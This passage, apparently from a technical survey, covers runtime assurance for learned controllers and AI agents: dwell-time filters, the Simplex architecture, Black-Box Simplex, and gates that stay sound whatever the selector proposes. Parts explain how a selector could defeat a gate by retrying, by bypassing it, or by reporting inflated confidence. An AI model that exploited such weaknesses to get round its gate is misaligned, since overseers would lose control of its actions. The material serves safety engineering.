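If no common measure is available, engineers can impose a *dwell time*, a minimum period for which each controller must run before the next switch. In the example, a dwell time of two steps prevents the instability, because the first controller chosen brings the state to zero before the selector can switch.

For linear controllers that are stable individually, a long enough dwell time always works. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, cite a 1996 paper by Morse for this result and extend it to selectors that occasionally switch faster. They require only that the number of switches in any period of length $t$ is at most

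$$N_0 + \frac{t}{\tau_D},$$

where $\tau_D$ is the average dwell time and $N_0$ allows for short bursts.

Their approach gives each controller its own energy measure. While a controller runs, its measure shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda t}$. A switch replaces one measure with another, which may be larger by a factor of at most $\mu$. After $N$ switches in time $t$, the current measure is therefore at most $\mu^N e^{-2\lambda t}$ times its starting value. It shrinks in the long run if

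$$\tau_D > \frac{\ln \mu}{2\lambda}.$$

A gate could enforce this with a clock and a counter, without examining the selector's reasons for switching.

### A filter that accepts any sequence of requests

Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, put a dwell-time filter between a learning selector and a library of controllers. The system may be nonlinear, and at every step an unknown disturbance of size at most $W$, such as a gust of wind, acts on it. Every controller must satisfy the following condition from every starting state, with the same constants:

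$$\|x_t\| \le \kappa\rho^t\|x_0\| + \beta W.$$

Here $\|x_t\|$ is the size of the state after $t$ steps. The constant $\kappa \ge 1$ allows for an initial overshoot, $\rho < 1$ sets the rate of recovery, and $\beta$ determines how much of the disturbance remains.

Suppose $\kappa = 3$ and $\rho = 0.9$. Without disturbances, the error may triple at first, and the bound on it then shrinks by 10% per step. The bound is 1.05 times the original error after 10 steps and 0.94 times after 11. A selector that switched every 10 steps could therefore start a new overshoot each time before the error was guaranteed to be smaller than at the previous switch.

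The filter remembers when the last switch happened. If fewer than $\tau$ steps have passed, it keeps the current controller, whatever the selector requests. Otherwise it grants the request. The lock must be long enough for the recovery to outweigh the overshoot, which means $\kappa\rho^\tau < 1$, or equivalently

$$\tau > \frac{\log\kappa}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

With the constants above, the right-hand side is about 10.4, so $\tau$ must be at least 11.

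The proof follows the state from one switch to the next. Write $\gamma = \kappa\rho^\tau$. At least $\tau$ steps separate two switches, so the state at the second is at most $\gamma$ times its size at the first, plus $\beta W$. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, these additions form a geometric series, and the state at any switch is no larger than $\|x_0\| + \beta W/(1-\gamma)$. Between switches, it can overshoot by a further factor of $\kappa$, and the disturbance can add another $\beta W$. At all times, therefore, the size of the state is at most $\kappa$ times its starting size plus $K$ times $\beta W$, where

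$$K = 1 + \frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof places no condition on the requests, so the bound holds even for requests chosen to destabilize the system. But the shortest permitted lock gives a weak bound. In the example, $K$ is about 52 at $\tau = 11$ and about 5.3 at $\tau = 22$. Even longer locks improve the bound only slightly, because $K$ never falls below $\kappa + 1 = 4$.

Nakamura and colleagues also prove a result about performance, which does depend on the selector. Their selector favours controllers that would have incurred low costs so far, and a sampling rule keeps it from changing its choice more often than necessary. Its *regret*, the expected extra cost compared with the best single controller, grows no faster than the square root of the running time. Replacing their selector with a different one would invalidate this bound on cost but not the bound on the state.

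The test used a simulated system with two state variables and four stable controllers. It used a seven-step lock, the shortest permitted with $\kappa = 5.2$ and $\rho = 0.78$. The matrices in the test imply that alternating two of the controllers at every step makes the state grow by about 18% every two steps.

In the first experiment, the costs changed at random. Over 500 trials, the method had much lower regret than an earlier algorithm that uses only the costs it incurs. But a version without the filter did about as well as the full method, so this experiment gave little evidence that the filter was needed. The second experiment used costs designed to encourage repeated switching between the two incompatible controllers. Over 300 trials, removing the filter led to much larger states and much higher regret. An unverified selector might fall into this switching pattern by accident, and ordinary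 testing might never produce it.

### Bounded is not the same as safe

A bounded state can still be far outside the region where the system is safe. In the experiments of Nakamura and colleagues, the system started at zero and each disturbance had size at most 0.2. The simulated states stayed small, but with their constants the theorem guarantees only a bound of about 289, which would not ensure that a drone stays inside a room. A safety argument must also show that every state within the bound is safe.

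A longer dwell time between switches may not be enough to keep a system safe. Mizzoni, van Goor and colleagues (2025), in *Switching Among Feedback-Linearizing Output Sets (Melds)*, studied a robot arm that switches between goals, such as positioning one of its two grippers or setting its joint angles. They proved that the arm stays in its safe region if the switches are far enough apart and the guaranteed bound on its error is smaller than the margin around the reference motion. Part of that error comes from mismatches between the motions that the different goals require. A longer dwell time reduces the disturbance from each switch but cannot remove these mismatches, so the designers must also make the reference motions compatible.

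The constants also have to be right, because a lock of $\tau$ steps may be too short if the true overshoot is larger than the assumed $\kappa$. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) notes that computing a dwell time usually requires full knowledge of the system's dynamics. Its algorithm estimates the dwell time from data instead. *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (Sun and Jadbabaie, 2026) allows for an unknown system that some candidate controllers would destabilize, and derives how long each trial must last to detect a bad controller reliably. The guarantee doesn't carry over to an arbitrary selector, because the paper's algorithm chooses which controller to try next.

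An AI agent may do more than choose a controller from a fixed list. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) analyzes agents that can retune controllers, switch between them, rearrange the software around them and change their goals. Eslami and Yu warn that changes that are harmless separately can interact to make the system unstable. The filter theorem covers only the choice of controller. If the agent can also adjust a controller's settings, the values of $\kappa$ and $\rho$ that engineers established beforehand may no longer apply. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, finds that researchers have mostly not analyzed the stability of switches triggered by language models.

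Finally, the filter has no exception for emergencies. If the drone's planner makes a choice every tenth of a second, a lock of 22 steps lasts 2.2 seconds. At 5 metres per second, the drone would travel 11 metres before another controller could take over. Hespanha and Morse describe a worse danger in nonlinear systems, where the state can diverge to infinity before a fixed dwell time ends. Nakamura and colleagues rule this out by requiring every controller to be stable from every state.

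One solution is to let a backup controller interrupt the lock. If the backup has the same constants as the rest of the library, the bound can still hold, but the backup must run for longer. The interrupted controller may have overshot without recovering at all, so the backup has to compensate for that overshoot as well as its own. The condition becomes $\kappa^2\rho^\tau < 1$, which roughly doubles the minimum time. With $\kappa = 3$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the backup must run for 21 steps instead of 11.

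### Choosing when to switch back

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) restricts switching in only one direction. Its delivery robot must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. A learned controller normally drives the robot, and a simpler backup can take over at any moment. The backup must then keep control for at least 12.45 seconds.

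They chose this number by simulating the backup from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. They counted the robot as recovered once it had stayed within 10 centimetres of the path for 1.5 seconds. They then set the lock's length to the longest recovery time recorded from any starting state where they trusted the backup to recover.

Jäger and colleagues then tested the design with a learned controller whose training they had deliberately cut short. On a track with square corners, this controller alone strayed up to 2.75 metres from the path. With the backup available, the largest deviation was 0.94 metres, which met the requirement but exceeded the maximum of 0.68 metres predicted by the earlier simulations. They attribute the difference to sharp turns that those simulations did not cover. The 12.45 seconds come from the same simulations, so a sharp turn could also make recovery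 take longer than the lock allows.

The long lock also slows the robot. The backup drives at no more than half a metre per second, so it covers about 6 metres before it can return control, while the straight sections of the track are only 7.5 or 10 metres long. Even with the fully trained controller, the robot's average speed on this track fell from 0.73 to 0.49 metres per second. Jäger and colleagues suggest that an average dwell time could let the learned controller drive more of the time, but switching back sooner would require stricter monitoring.

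## The Simplex architecture: an unverified controller with a verified backup

The delivery robot, with its learned controller and slower backup, follows the Simplex architecture. An unverified *advanced controller* runs the machine as long as a verified *baseline controller* could still take over safely, and a *decision module* checks this at every step. The decision module acts as the gate, the baseline controller as the fallback, and the advanced controller as the selector, although it usually proposes a command, such as a steering angle, instead of choosing a component from a library.

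### A design for safe upgrades

Critical systems often ran copies of the same program on several computers and acted on the majority's output. Sha and colleagues objected that copies share the same design errors. Voting also discourages improvement, because the old copies outvote an upgraded minority, while a bug in an upgraded majority brings the system down. Simplex instead lets two controllers give different commands, provided that both keep the machine within the same safety limits. Sha and colleagues demonstrated it with software that balanced a pendulum upside down, and invited the audience to insert bugs into the software while it ran.

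In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues applied the design to a vapour-deposition system used to make semiconductors. Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* presented the design more generally. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, described it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

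Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable.

### Why a safe next state is not enough

A small program can check that a list is in order, but a decision module often cannot check that a steering command is correct. In Sha's solution, the module instead rejects any command that might take the machine outside the region where the backup can stabilize it, and accepts all others, even though they may be incorrect.

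The next state can be safe even though an accident is already unavoidable, because a moving machine takes time to stop. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe a simulated rover whose backup starts by braking as hard as it can. From speed $v$, with maximum deceleration $a$, the rover stops within

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, with a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.2 metres to stop. It must also stay 0.2 metres from every obstacle, and the decision module adds 0.01 metres in case part of an obstacle sticks out between two sensor beams. At top speed, the backup can therefore guarantee safety only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away.

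Suppose the rover is 0.45 metres from a wall and driving straight at it. The next step lasts a tenth of a second and would bring it to 0.37 metres. That position is safe, but the rover could not stop from there until it was 0.17 metres from the wall, which is too close. The module must refuse the command now, while the backup can still stop the rover at 0.25 metres. A module that checked only the next position would allow three more steps and refuse the fourth at 0.21 metres, and the rover would stop about a centimetre from the wall. Faster vehicles need much more distance to stop. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and 100 metres from 40 metres per second.

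Phan and colleagues define the general condition as follows. Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows state $s$ after command $a$, let $\beta(s)$ be the backup's command, and let $U$ be the set of unsafe states. The *recoverable region* $R$ is the largest set for which

$$R \cap U = \emptyset \quad\text{and}\quad s \in R \Rightarrow f(s,\beta(s)) \in R.$$

The module must refuse any command $a$ for which $f(s,a)$ lies outside $R$. If the machine starts in $R$, it then stays there forever, because each step uses either a command that the module has checked will lead to a state in $R$ or the backup's command, which leads to one by definition. This holds whatever commands the advanced controller issues. $R$ is an invariant like the one for a whole library, except that the module enforces it by refusing commands that would break it.

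The proof assumes that the advanced controller cannot interfere with the backup. Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the advanced controller cannot corrupt the backup, and that the backup always runs on time and works correctly despite those faults. In the 1995 design, the safety controller handles the advanced software's communication with the rest of the system, which is a form of no-bypass rule. It can also have higher priority on the processor, so that a runaway program cannot use up the time the safety controller needs.

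### Handing control back and learning from refusals

Early versions of Simplex disabled the advanced controller after one unrecoverable command, until a person enabled it again. Phan and colleagues let the decision module return control to the advanced controller automatically. Their rover's neural controller regains control when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which guarantees that the module will not have to intervene in the next four steps. In other examples, they simulate the neural controller for several steps and return control if the simulation does not trigger the backup.

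The rule for returning control does not affect safety, because the module still checks every command. A poorly chosen rule could make control switch back and forth so often that the rover makes no progress, but it could not take the rover out of the recoverable region.

While the backup drives, the neural controller keeps proposing commands, which the rover does not carry out. The system simulates the effect of each command and trains the neural controller on the result, with a large penalty for unrecoverable commands. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs among 12 fixed obstacles, and the neural controller received about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues tested the neural controller without the backup from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it proposed one in 8 runs and reached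 the target in 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less than these updates.

The network has to learn from its own rejected commands. In a separate experiment with an inverted pendulum, one method trained controllers on the backup's command in place of each unrecoverable command they proposed. These controllers still proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. Controllers trained with the original command kept and penalized did so in none of the runs. A learning selector that is corrected by a gate but not trained on its rejected commands can therefore remain permanently dependent on the gate.

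### Black-Box Simplex: checking a plan instead of proving a backup

A backup with a proven recoverable region is often hard to build. If the machine's dynamics and safety limits are linear, engineers can compute the backup and the switching rule together. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) constructs backups for a harder case, systems that combine continuous motion with abrupt changes of mode. There is no direct method for nonlinear systems in general.

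*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) therefore allows the backup to be unverified too. The decision module always stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked. The sequence must be *permanently safe*, meaning that, under any disturbances the model allows, the machine stays within its safety limits if it carries out the commands in order and then repeats the last one forever. A car's sequence might steer it to the side of the road and stop it there.

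Each step of the system goes as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a single command.
2. The backup builds a longer sequence $\bar t$ that begins with that command.
3. The *update* function checks $\bar t$ from the current state. If it is permanently safe, it replaces the stored sequence $\bar s$. Otherwise, $\bar s$ stays.
4. The *step* function sends the first stored command to the machine and removes it from the sequence. If only one command remains, it stays in storage for repeated use.
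5. The machine moves to its next state, and the cycle begins again.

By the safety theorem, the machine stays within its limits whatever the two controllers produce, provided that it starts with a permanently safe sequence and its decision module is *correct*, meaning that the module accepts only permanently safe sequences. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Suppose the stored sequence is permanently safe from the current state. The update function either keeps it or replaces it with another permanently safe sequence. Carrying out the first command leads to a permitted state from which the rest of the sequence is permanently safe, so the assumption holds again at the next step.

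A module that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one, about *transparency*. The machine always carries out the advanced controller's own command if three conditions hold:

- Every command it proposes leads to a state from which a permanently safe sequence exists. If disturbances are possible, one sequence must work for all of them.
- The backup finds a permanently safe sequence starting with the proposed command whenever there is one.
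- The decision module accepts every permanently safe sequence.

Safety does not require any of these conditions. If the backup fails to find a good plan, the module overrides the advanced controller unnecessarily, but the machine remains safe.

### Robots and aircraft with two unreliable controllers

In the first case study, simulated robots start on a circle of radius 10 and try to reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. Both controllers plan by numerical optimization, which Mehmood and colleagues stopped early to produce mistakes. With seven robots, at step 11 the backup proposed paths that crossed, and the stored sequence steered the robots apart. With 12, the module used the stored sequence 10 times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

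The module accepted a plan if the robots stayed at least 1.7 units apart throughout it and the straight lines they would travel along afterwards did not cross. The second test is not quite sufficient, because two robots travelling in opposite directions along parallel lines one unit apart would pass the test and still come too close. No such case caused a collision in the experiments, but engineers now also have to make a correct argument about what happens after the plan ends.

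The second case study simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flying towards one another across a circle. The backup used neural networks derived from a drone collision-avoidance system that was designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. Black-Box Simplex had to keep every pair at least 1,500 feet apart.

| Aircraft | Closest distance with the original networks | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
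|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | unsafe | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but caused much larger detours than necessary. With 15, the aircraft fell into a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

With Black-Box Simplex, engineers no longer have to prove in advance that the backup is safe, but they have to trust the program that checks plans, the model it uses, the argument that each plan ends safely, and the first stored plan. In the aircraft example, that first plan had every aircraft fly in clockwise circles. The original Simplex design also relies on a model, but its decision module only predicts one step and looks up whether the resulting state is recoverable, while Black-Box Simplex must predict the whole plan while the machine is running.

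### Choosing among several backups

A decision module that checks every command works much the same with many unverified controllers as with one, because the check does not depend on which controller proposed the command. If the selector instead picks a controller that runs for a while without further checks, the initial check must cover every state that controller could reach before the next one.

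A library of backups requires more information. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) gives each backup a profile that records the states from which it can recover under different conditions, the longest time it needs, and the region in which it can hand control back. For the paper's delivery robot, the relevant condition is how sharply the path bends. The module needs information about the bends ahead for the whole recovery time, and it accepts a state only if the backup can recover from it on all of them.

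The learned controller may continue as long as one backup is suitable, but the module must record which one. During a recovery, the module may switch to another backup only if the next state lies within that backup's region. The new backup must also have a shorter recovery time, which limits the number of switches. A slow backup with a large region can therefore begin the recovery and a faster one can finish it. In simulation, this let the robot drift an average of 0.44 metres from its path before the module intervened, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for the two backups separately. The learned controller regains control when the robot reaches the hand-back region, so the module doesn't need the 12.45-second lock used in the earlier design.

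### Wrong models, bad sensors and late answers

Tests on the same robot show how much safety depends on the model. Jäger and colleagues reversed the robot's steering commands to imitate a fault and required it to stay within 1 metre of the path. When the simulator used the same equations as the proof, looking one step ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs. The deviation reached 3.3 metres in a more realistic simulator with slipping wheels, and 11.4 metres on the real robot.

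With a horizon of ten steps, or half a second, the real robot stayed within the 1-metre limit when it had either backup alone, but broke the limit three times when it could switch between them. Only a 15-step horizon kept it within the limit in every circular test, with a largest deviation of 0.68 metres. The longer horizon is a safety margin chosen by experiment, so the original proof does not show that it is large enough. In a later test on an urban track, a 12-step horizon kept a learned controller within 0.42 metres over three runs, but the test included no deliberate faults.

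*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor for differences between the machine and its model. If the model becomes unreliable, the system can switch to a more robust backup, even if the machine still appears to be well inside its safe region. The F-16 results also depend on an accurate model. A margin of half a foot is enough in a simulation, where the model used for prediction exactly matches the simulated aircraft, but not for real aircraft.

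Even a perfect model makes wrong predictions if the starting state is wrong. If the rover's sensors report obstacles as 0.05 metres farther away than they are, a measured distance of 0.41 metres is really 0.36. The rover would then stop 0.16 metres from the obstacle, inside its safety margin. When the size of the error has a known limit, the module can check every state consistent with the measurements. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven robots in about 1.5 milliseconds. But the stored commands do not respond to new measurements, so the range of possible positions grows as the plan continues, and the module has to reject more plans.

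Some sensor failures have no such limit. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a perception system that omits a pedestrian from its description of the scene. The later reasoning can be flawless and still fail to account for the pedestrian. A backup controller that relies on the same description would repeat the mistake, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the pattern to perception itself, where learned and safety-focused parts cooperate.

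Checks also have to finish in time. In Jäger and colleagues' tests, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, with 50 milliseconds available, but a worst case observed in testing is not a proven limit. Black-Box Simplex tolerates delays better because the machine can follow its stored plan until a check finishes. Frequent delays would still keep the advanced controller from performing its task. The F-16 simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that speed, checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the system makes a new decision every two seconds. Running the simulations in parallel could solve this.

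### When there is nowhere safe to retreat

Unlike the rover, an aircraft cannot stop and wait. It can circle safely, but only until its fuel runs low. Mehmood and colleagues suggest circling to give people time to intervene, so the stored plan depends on someone doing so.

In an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes, the backup can switch off the pump but cannot take back a dose. The decision module must therefore predict, before each dose, whether blood sugar would fall too low even with the pump off. In simulations, Phan and colleagues used a deliberately undertrained controller, which proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it did so in none. Their definition of a recoverable state accounts only for dangerously low blood sugar. Leaving the pump off for too long can make blood sugar dangerously high, so the system cannot safely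 stay on the backup indefinitely.

The same problem appears when engineers extend Simplex to larger systems. Zheng and colleagues propose Simplex as the runtime layer for machines that use foundation models (large general-purpose AI models). However capable the learned part is, it may act only while the safety conditions hold. *GURU* (2026) applies the pattern at several levels of a system for engineering and operations. Learned agents make proposals, validated solvers and collision-avoidance algorithms provide the verified alternative, and a rules engine decides between them. At each level, somebody has to specify what counts as a successful retreat.

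*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested Simplex monitoring over entire journeys. Simulated cars received faulty high-level commands that could make them skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use too much of their fuel budget. An ordinary Simplex monitor detected none of these faults because it checked only for unsafe driving. The cars completed 44% of their missions, the same as with no monitor. With a monitor that also predicted whether the mission was still possible, they completed 73%.

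In all 30 remaining failures, the fallback activated but did not prevent the failure. In 24 of them, the driving itself became unsafe. The fallback kept the car in its lane and slowed it down, which may prevent a crash but does not get the car to a missed checkpoint. To guarantee that the car completes its mission within the fuel limit, the fallback would have to be a trusted planner that could still finish the journey, and the monitor would have to intervene while finishing within that limit was still possible.

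### What a software agent can fall back on

Refusing a call does not change the booking agent's database, but it can leave a task half done. Suppose a customer wants to change flights, and the agent cancels the old reservation before booking the new one. If the gate then refuses the new booking because it costs too much, the customer has no flight. Each decision may follow the rules, but the gate allowed the cancellation without checking that the agent had an acceptable way to continue.

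The recoverability condition suggests a stricter gate, which would allow the cancellation only if there were a checked plan either to complete the exchange or to restore the original booking. The gate might first place a hold on the new seat so that another customer could not take it. *POLAR* (2026), a system that scores how reversible an agent's actions are, does not go this far. The version tested checks proposed tool calls against the current state but does not simulate the full resulting state.

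The cleanest fallback is to delay the effects until the whole task is ready. *Cordon* (2026) holds an agent's changes inside a transaction so that it can discard them together if something goes wrong. In 15 trials, discarding them took a median of 4.17 milliseconds. This works well for changes the system controls, such as file edits, but it cannot recall an email that has already gone out.

For actions that have taken effect, engineers can prepare *compensating actions*, such as a refund for a payment, and run them in reverse order after a failure. *POLAR* traces this approach to database research from 1987 and describes SagaLLM, a 2025 system that uses a language model to generate the compensating actions. Such a backup is unverified, so a trusted program would have to check it before the first action, as Black-Box Simplex checks a plan. Some actions have no inverse, so *A Five-Plane Reference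 Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) specifies compensation only where it is available.

Stopping the agent is no substitute for a verified backup. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) proposes a Simplex-style supervisor that can terminate agents stuck in loops. In its tests, one of the older models calculated the correct average profit from a file, then repeated the calculation until it ran out of turns. Terminating that agent would be harmless because it was only reading. If it had cancelled one booking but not yet made the new one, the supervisor would still have needed a way to finish or undo the exchange.

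A gate may be unable to determine whether an action has happened. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) considers tools whose replies do not reliably show what they did. For example, a payment might go through even though the tool reports an error, and a retry would then pay twice. The paper proposes checking the actual state before retrying.

Restoring an agent to an earlier saved state can cause the same harm. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that pays someone $500 and then crashes. After a restart from the saved state, the language model generates a new reference number for the same payment, so the bank treats it as a separate transaction and pays another $500. None of the 12 agent frameworks in the paper's survey ensured that each tool call took effect exactly once. A trusted program could prevent this error by choosing the reference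 number before the first attempt and storing it where a restart cannot erase it, if the bank rejects duplicates.

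## Making the guarantee independent of the selector

If a gate sometimes makes mistakes, a selector can get an unsafe command past it by retrying. The decision modules in the previous section calculate whether a command is safe, but many gates for learned systems can only estimate this, for example with a neural network that scores each proposal or a statistical test on noisy sensor readings. Wan and colleagues work out what such a gate must guarantee so that engineers can retrain or replace the selector without redoing the safety argument.

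### How retrying defeats a small error rate

Suppose a gate wrongly admits 5% of bad proposals. The selector makes a bad proposal, the gate refuses it, and the selector tries something else. If every proposal is bad and the gate's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ proposals gets through is

$$1-(1-0.05)^k,$$

which is 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50.

In Wan and colleagues' example, the safety of each action depends on a different part of the system's state, and the gate measures each part with separate noise. Each check meets its 5% error rate, but the gate as a whole almost certainly fails eventually. This can happen without a malicious selector, because language models and planners often generate several candidates and run the first one that passes, or try again after a refusal.

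In practice some proposals are good, and the result then depends on how many. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula for the share of accepted candidates that are correct. If a fraction $p$ of proposals are good, and the gate admits a fraction $\tau$ of the good ones and $f$ of the bad ones, that share is

$$\frac{p\tau}{p\tau+(1-p)f}.$$

If a gate admits every good proposal and 5% of bad ones, the share of admitted actions that are bad depends on the selector. That share is about 5% when half of the selector's proposals are good, and 83% when only one in 100 is good. A safety argument based on the gate's error rate would therefore have to be redone whenever retraining changed the selector's proposals.

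These figures assume independent errors. If the gate's errors coincide completely, so that it admits either all the bad proposals or none, the risk stays at 5% however often the selector tries. If the errors never coincide, the risk is 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. In general, for $k$ bad proposals with a false-admission rate of $\alpha$ each, the risk lies between $\alpha$ and $\min(1, k\alpha)$.

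Requiring each proposal to pass several checks helps less when the checks tend to miss the same errors. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, considers a language model whose answers are right half the time and a check that misses 30% of the wrong ones. If five such checks were independent, only 0.24% of the answers that passed them all would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks of the same wrong answer, 4.7% would be wrong. If 10% of wrong answers pass every check, at least 9% of the accepted answers will be wrong, however many checks there are. These figures are calculations from a model, not measurements of working agents. Han recommends using checks of a different kind, such as another model family or another source of evidence, instead of adding more of the same.

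According to *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), showing that a verifier wrongly admits at most 5% of failing proposals requires testing it on about 59 separate failing tasks and seeing no wrong admissions. To keep the risk of a wrong admission below 5% over 50 tries without assuming independence, the rate per proposal would have to be 0.1%, which by the same calculation requires about 3,000 failing tasks. Something trusted must also count the selector's tries, because otherwise the selector could make more than 50.

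### Certifying a set of actions

The solution that Wan and colleagues propose is to certify a whole set of actions at once. Let $x$ be the true state of the system. An action is *viable* in that state if taking it keeps the system within its specification and leaves the fallback able to take over. Write $A_{\text{viable}}(x)$ for the set of viable actions. Before each decision, the gate computes a set $\widehat A$ of actions that it is willing to admit, and the selector may choose any of them. The gate fails if $\widehat A$ contains even one action that is not viable:

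$$\widehat A \not\subseteq A_{\text{viable}}(x).$$

A gate is *setwise sound* at level $\bar\alpha$ if the probability of this failure is at most $\bar\alpha$. The 5% in the retry example is only the probability that the gate admits one particular bad action. The gate's set in that example contains every action whose check would pass. With 50 bad actions, the set contains at least one of them with probability 0.92, so the gate is not setwise sound at any useful level.

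A gate can achieve setwise soundness by estimating the state once and using that estimate to check every action. Suppose a rover's sensors put a wall 0.6 metres away, and engineers have shown that the true distance is at least 0.5 metres with probability 99%. The gate admits a command only if the rover could still stop safely with the wall at 0.5 metres. If the wall is at least that far away, every admitted command is safe. In the other 1% of cases, a selector that tries many commands may well find an unsafe one that the gate admits. The risk of admitting an unsafe command is therefore at most 1%, however many commands the selector tries.

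In general, the gate computes a region $C$ that contains the true state with high probability, and admits only actions that are viable everywhere in it:

$$A_{\text{common}}(C)=\bigcap_{x\in C}A_{\text{viable}}(x).$$

The region must contain the true values of all the variables at once. Wan and colleagues point out that 13 independent 95% intervals all contain their true values only 51% of the time. A standard correction raises this to 95% by widening each interval from 1.96 to about 2.89 standard errors on either side.

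### The theorem

For a single decision, the main theorem states that

$$\max_{\text{selectors}}\Pr(\text{a non-viable proposal takes effect})=\Pr\big(\widehat A\not\subseteq A_{\text{viable}}(x)\big).$$

The maximum is over selectors that may have access to the true state, all the sensor noise so far and the gate's set. A non-viable proposal can take effect only if it is in $\widehat A$, in which case the gate has already failed. Conversely, whenever the gate fails, a selector with full information can find the non-viable action in $\widehat A$ and propose it. Setwise soundness is therefore necessary and sufficient for a limit on bad admissions that holds for every selector.

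Viability is sufficient for safety but not necessary. An action that is not viable only lacks a guarantee. A drone could leave the region where its fallback works and still land safely because its planner happened to fly well.

Safe admissions make the system safe only if two more conditions hold. One is the no-bypass rule, under which the selector can act only by submitting proposals to the gate. In the theorem, a proposal takes effect if it is in $\widehat A$, and otherwise the fallback takes over. If the selector can command the motors directly 2% of the time, the gate provides no protection during that time. Real systems have broken this rule, as a later section describes.

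The other condition is that engineers must certify the fallback at design time. The certificate must guarantee that the system meets its specification for the whole run if every proposal that takes effect is viable and the fallback takes over only after steps at which the gate's set was sound. This guarantee may fail with at most some small probability $\eta$, and that bound must hold for every selector. A fallback that engineers have tested only in the situations the current selector produces would not qualify.

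Under these conditions, the risk over a whole run of $T$ decisions is bounded by

$$\Pr(\text{violation})\;\le\;\Gamma+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t+\eta.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the probability that the region fails to contain the true state at some point during the run, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability that the gate admits something outside $A_{\text{common}}$ at step $t$. The Simplex architecture, with one proposal per step and a fully known state, is the special case in which only $\eta$ remains.

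A drone flight with 100 decisions might have $\Gamma=1\%$ and $\eta=0.1\%$. If the gate evaluates actions by random simulation and has a 0.1% chance of error per decision, those errors add 10 percentage points, for a total of 11.1%. If it instead uses a fixed calculation that never admits an action outside $A_{\text{common}}$, every $\varepsilon_t$ is zero and the total is 1.1%. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics only to estimate the state and making the admission step deterministic.

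The value of $\Gamma$ must also hold for every selector, which it does if it follows from known limits on sensor noise. It may not hold if engineers calibrated the region on recorded runs of one selector, because a new selector could take the drone into conditions, such as fast turns near walls, where the estimates are worse.

### What can change and what cannot

The guarantee still holds if engineers retrain the selector or replace it in the middle of a run, as long as they don't change the state estimate, the admission calculation or the fallback. It holds even if the new selector learns how the gate behaves and retries after a rejection.

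*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the "selector" was a student pilot. In May 2016, the pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system worked from the aircraft's path and the terrain, so it did not need to predict what the pilot would do.

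A bad selector is still a drawback, because the gate refuses more of its proposals and the fallback runs more often. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance should add to engineers' confidence in a system, not replace all confidence in its main controller.

Information from the selector can undermine the guarantee. The gate can safely use the selector's suggestions if it only removes actions from a set it has already certified. But if the gate skips its checks when the selector reports high confidence, a malicious selector could bypass them by always reporting maximum confidence, and the theorem would then give no protection. An honest but overconfident model could do the same damage. For the booking agent, a rule such as "skip the flown-status check if the model is at least 99% sure" would make the safety case depend on the model's judgement again.

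### What the gate cannot observe

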